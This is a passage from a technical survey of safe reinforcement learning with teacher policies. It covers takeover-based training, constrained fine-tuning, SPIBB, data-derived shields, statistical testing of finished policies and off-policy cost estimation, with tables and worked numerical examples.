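where $p_T$ is the highest chance that the teacher's action is unsafe in any state, and $K_\eta$ measures how wide a range of actions the teacher accepts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K_\eta = 1$, the bracket equals 120. Even if the teacher errs only once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 1.2 failures, so it does not rule out a crash.

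In their simulated driving tests, training costs stayed close to zero. The table shows how the finished policies performed in 50 new driving scenes, where the students had no teacher. Each crash has a cost of 1.

| Policy | Cost per episode | Journeys completed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained with PPO-Lagrangian | 1.26 | 86% |
| Student trained with takeovers | 0.56 | 85% |
| DAgger | 0.67 | 66% |
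| Behaviour cloning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, short training | 1.03 | 43% |
| CPO, short training | 1.71 | 21% |

The student trained with takeovers crashed less than half as often as its teacher and completed almost as many journeys. The clone crashed least, but it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the student trained with takeovers. CPO trained for only about 200,000 steps, a fiftieth as many as for the Point robot in Safety Gym, so its result is weak evidence of how a fully trained CPO policy would perform.

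Takeovers can also teach the student to rely on the teacher. When Peng and colleagues removed their limit on how often the teacher could intervene, the student learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. During training the teacher always rescued it, and it still collected the reward. Without the teacher, it completed no journeys. The full method therefore treats each takeover as a cost and uses a Lagrangian multiplier to limit how often takeovers happen.

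In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher, the guide, in a simulator to move around while avoiding hazards, without information about the student's task. In the new task, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step for the rest of the episode. This can work with a limit of 25 unsafe steps, but not if even one is unacceptable.

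In the Safety Gym tests, only this method and that of Peng and colleagues stayed within the limit throughout training. The student trained with Peng and colleagues' method was not safe when it acted alone, despite that method's good results in the driving tests. The guided student was safe alone because its training also rewarded it for choosing actions the guide would probably take. The guide's safety depends on the assumption that actions have the same costs in the simulator as in the new task.

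More recent work focuses on when to switch control between teacher and student. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the teacher's usual path and let the student drive while it stays well inside. This led to fewer switches than earlier methods. But if the region is too narrow, the teacher drives nearly all the time and the method becomes ordinary cloning, while if it is too wide, training stops too early. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) also finds that the timing of takeovers affects how useful the data are.

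### Constrained training after imitation

A designer can also train the cloned student further with CPO or a similar algorithm. This lets the student correct its behaviour using the costs of its own actions.

Jain and colleagues trained their simulated hand this way. The hand learned to move the ball successfully at least 95% of the time with CPO, TRPO, or TRPO plus a penalty in the reward, but it left the permitted cylinder least often with CPO. All three versions started from the same kind of clone, so the difference came from the constrained training, not the demonstrations.

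Because of the constraint, CPO needed more training data, especially when the cylinder was narrow. The designers also had to extend the cylinder by 10% at each end because the hand could not otherwise learn to grasp the ball.

Starting from a safe policy does not guarantee safe training. Yang and colleagues pre-trained CPO to explore safely, then trained it with a reward for reaching goals. The pre-training brought no safety benefit. They suspect the policy had difficulty adapting to the new reward. A policy that starts pursuing goals also visits new states, where its cost estimates may be poor.

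Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, tried to make this transition safer by keeping the old policy available. They first train a policy offline, along with a *world model*, a network that predicts future images, rewards and costs. They then freeze that policy and train a new one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the program chooses between them at random with probabilities

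$$P(a_k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{Q(s,a_k)}{Q_{\max}} - \frac{Q_C(s,a_k)}{C_{\max}}\right]\right)$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the highest possible reward and cost. An action with a high predicted reward and a low predicted cost is more likely to win, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the choice less random.

The offline data came in equal parts from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random policy. The table shows the results in Safety-Gymnasium, where the robots navigated by camera.

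| Task | Cost before and after fine-tuning | Reward before and after | Cost of CPO trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 1.4 → 0.2 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 45 |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.5 → 2.1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 76 |
| Point robot, pushing | 18.1 → 0.1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 35 |
| Point robot, harder goals | 7.5 → 0.23 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 51 |
| Car, harder goals | 1.6 → 0.07 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 52 |

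Fine-tuning improved both reward and safety on every task. The comparison with CPO is less informative because FOSP is designed to reach zero cost, while CPO's objective does not reward reducing cost below its limit.

Cao and colleagues also varied the proportion of safe to unsafe data in the offline dataset. Mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned a high reward but often broke the constraint, while mostly unsafe data made the policy too cautious. They attribute both results to the world model, which cannot predict costs accurately when trained on unbalanced data. A dataset from a safe teacher would therefore be a poor starting point for this method.

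They then tested a real robot arm with obstacles that were missing from its data. In one of the three tasks, the arm hit an obstacle in 60% of trials before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. With 20 trials per stage, it collided about eight times during fine-tuning. The final figure is uncertain, because four collisions in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%.

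### Falling back on the teacher where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) needs no new episodes and lets the student depart from the teacher only where the data are plentiful. If an action appears in a state fewer times than a threshold $N_\wedge$, the student takes it exactly as often as the teacher did. The student gives all the remaining probability to the best action that meets the threshold.

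Suppose the dataset contains 100 visits to a junction, and the threshold is 10.

| Action | Times recorded | Teacher's probability | Estimated reward | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 70 | 70% | 10 | 0% |
| Short detour | 27 | 27% | 12 | 97% |
| Through the gap | 3 | 3% | too few data | 3% |

The student takes the gap 3% of the time, as the teacher did, whether the three recorded attempts went well or all ended in a crash. A variant lets the student drop rarely recorded actions like this one. It loses the theoretical guarantee, but it was safer in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues.

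The guarantee is that, with high probability, the student earns at least the teacher's reward minus a margin $\zeta$. If an algorithm has no fallback, the number of recordings it needs of every action in every state is

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For a grid of 25 cells with four moves, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a margin of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, this comes to about 8 million.

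SPIBB falls back on the baseline policy for rarely recorded actions, so those actions need not meet any such requirement. However, the theorem is informative only if the threshold for falling back is very large. Researchers use thresholds as low as 3 or 7, for which the theoretical margin exceeds any possible reward, so the evidence that SPIBB works with such thresholds is experimental.

"Safe" in this method's name means "not much worse than the teacher", which is weaker than a bound on harm. If the teacher crashes in 10% of its episodes, a student that also crashes in 10% can satisfy the guarantee. If the reward omits crashes, the student could crash more often and still satisfy it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object similarly in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB assumes a safe teacher and guarantees no minimum level of safety.

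The student also needs the teacher's action probabilities, which a dataset such as DSRL does not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) shows that estimates from the recordings can replace them, and proves bounds for problems with finitely many states. If the recordings come from several teachers, such an estimate gives only the blended policy discussed earlier.

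### A shield computed from the data

A *shield* blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Computing one normally requires an accurate model of the environment. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues showed how to compute one from a dataset if someone also supplies lists of the unsafe states and target states and a map of the possible moves between states.

Their method first estimates the probability of each possible move and puts an interval around it. For an action recorded $N$ times, the interval extends on each side by

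$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. The method then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. For every action, it calculates the risk of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, and it blocks the action if this risk reaches a limit $\theta$.

Suppose the estimated chance that an action leads to a hazard is zero. With $\delta_T = 0.001$, the worst-case chance is still about 19% after 100 recordings and about 2% after 10,000. Meeting a limit of 1% would require around 38,000 recordings. A careful teacher that seldom tries an action therefore provides little evidence for allowing it.

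Galesloot and colleagues applied the shield to SPIBB, including its fallback. If the teacher sometimes takes an action that the shield blocks, the student redistributes that action's probability among the permitted actions. The student therefore doesn't need to trust the teacher in every state.

They prove that, with a chosen confidence (90% in their tests), every permitted action has a true risk of at most $\theta$. This holds if at least one action in each state meets the limit. In a state where none does, their program still permits the least risky actions.

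The calculation also assumes that the student behaves as safely as possible after the action, and it ignores risks already taken, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed the limit $\theta$ on each action. Suppose a shortcut has a 5% chance of a crash, the route afterwards is safe and $\theta$ is 20%. The shield permits the shortcut every time, but a student that takes it 20 times in one episode has a 64% chance of crashing at least once.

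Each of the four tests had 1,000 runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded students did better than the average unshielded student. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded students almost never learned unsafe behaviour, but with few data they also never reached the goal. Shielding helped most when datasets were small. All four tests had a finite number of states and up to five actions, so they don't show how well the method would work for robots with continuous movements.

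The shield takes a list of unsafe states as input, so it does not identify those states itself. If the list omits the vase in Safety Gym, the shield will not stop the robot from knocking it over.

### Testing the finished student

Whatever the training method, a tester can run the finished student and count its over-limit episodes. If their true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 episodes, this is

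$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If none of 300 test episodes goes over the limit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the student's rate of going over is below 1%, because a student with a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When no episode goes over, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes. If one of the 300 episodes goes over, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

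The bound is less informative about the average cost. If 1% of episodes cost 1,000 each, they add 10 to the average. Such episodes could raise a student's average from 20 to 30 and still not occur in the test. Testing many students also weakens the result. If a developer tests 20 students that each have a rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen student again on new episodes.

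The result also holds only for the conditions tested. For example, the robot arm of Cao and colleagues had high collision rates because it met obstacles that its training data did not include. Tests can cover such changes only if the testers think of them in advance.

A student can be tested safely in a simulator, but on a physical machine every failed episode may harm someone. If a student goes over the limit in 10% of episodes, testing on the machine will probably reveal this quickly, but by causing a real accident.

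### Estimating the cost from old recordings

It would be safer to estimate the student's cost from the teacher's recordings, without running the student at all. This is *off-policy evaluation*. A standard method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the student would have been more likely to produce:

$$\hat J_C(\pi_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(\tau_i) \prod_t \frac{\pi_S(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

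The estimate is correct on average if the teacher sometimes takes every action the student might take. But the weight is a product of one ratio per step, so small differences build up. If the teacher turns left or right with equal probability and the student turns left 60% of the time, the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. It is about 50 after 100 steps and about $10^{17}$ after 1,000. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, and no realistic dataset is large enough to make it reliable. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that policy-improvement methods based on importance sampling can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

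Predicting future cost with a network avoids these weights, but the predictions are unreliable for actions missing from the data. Reusing the network that trained the student is especially risky, because the student tends to choose actions whose costs that network underestimates.

Recordings of a very safe teacher make the problem worse. If the teacher never incurred a cost, $C(\tau_i)$ is zero for every recorded episode, so the importance-sampling estimate of cost is zero for any student, even one that drives into hazards.
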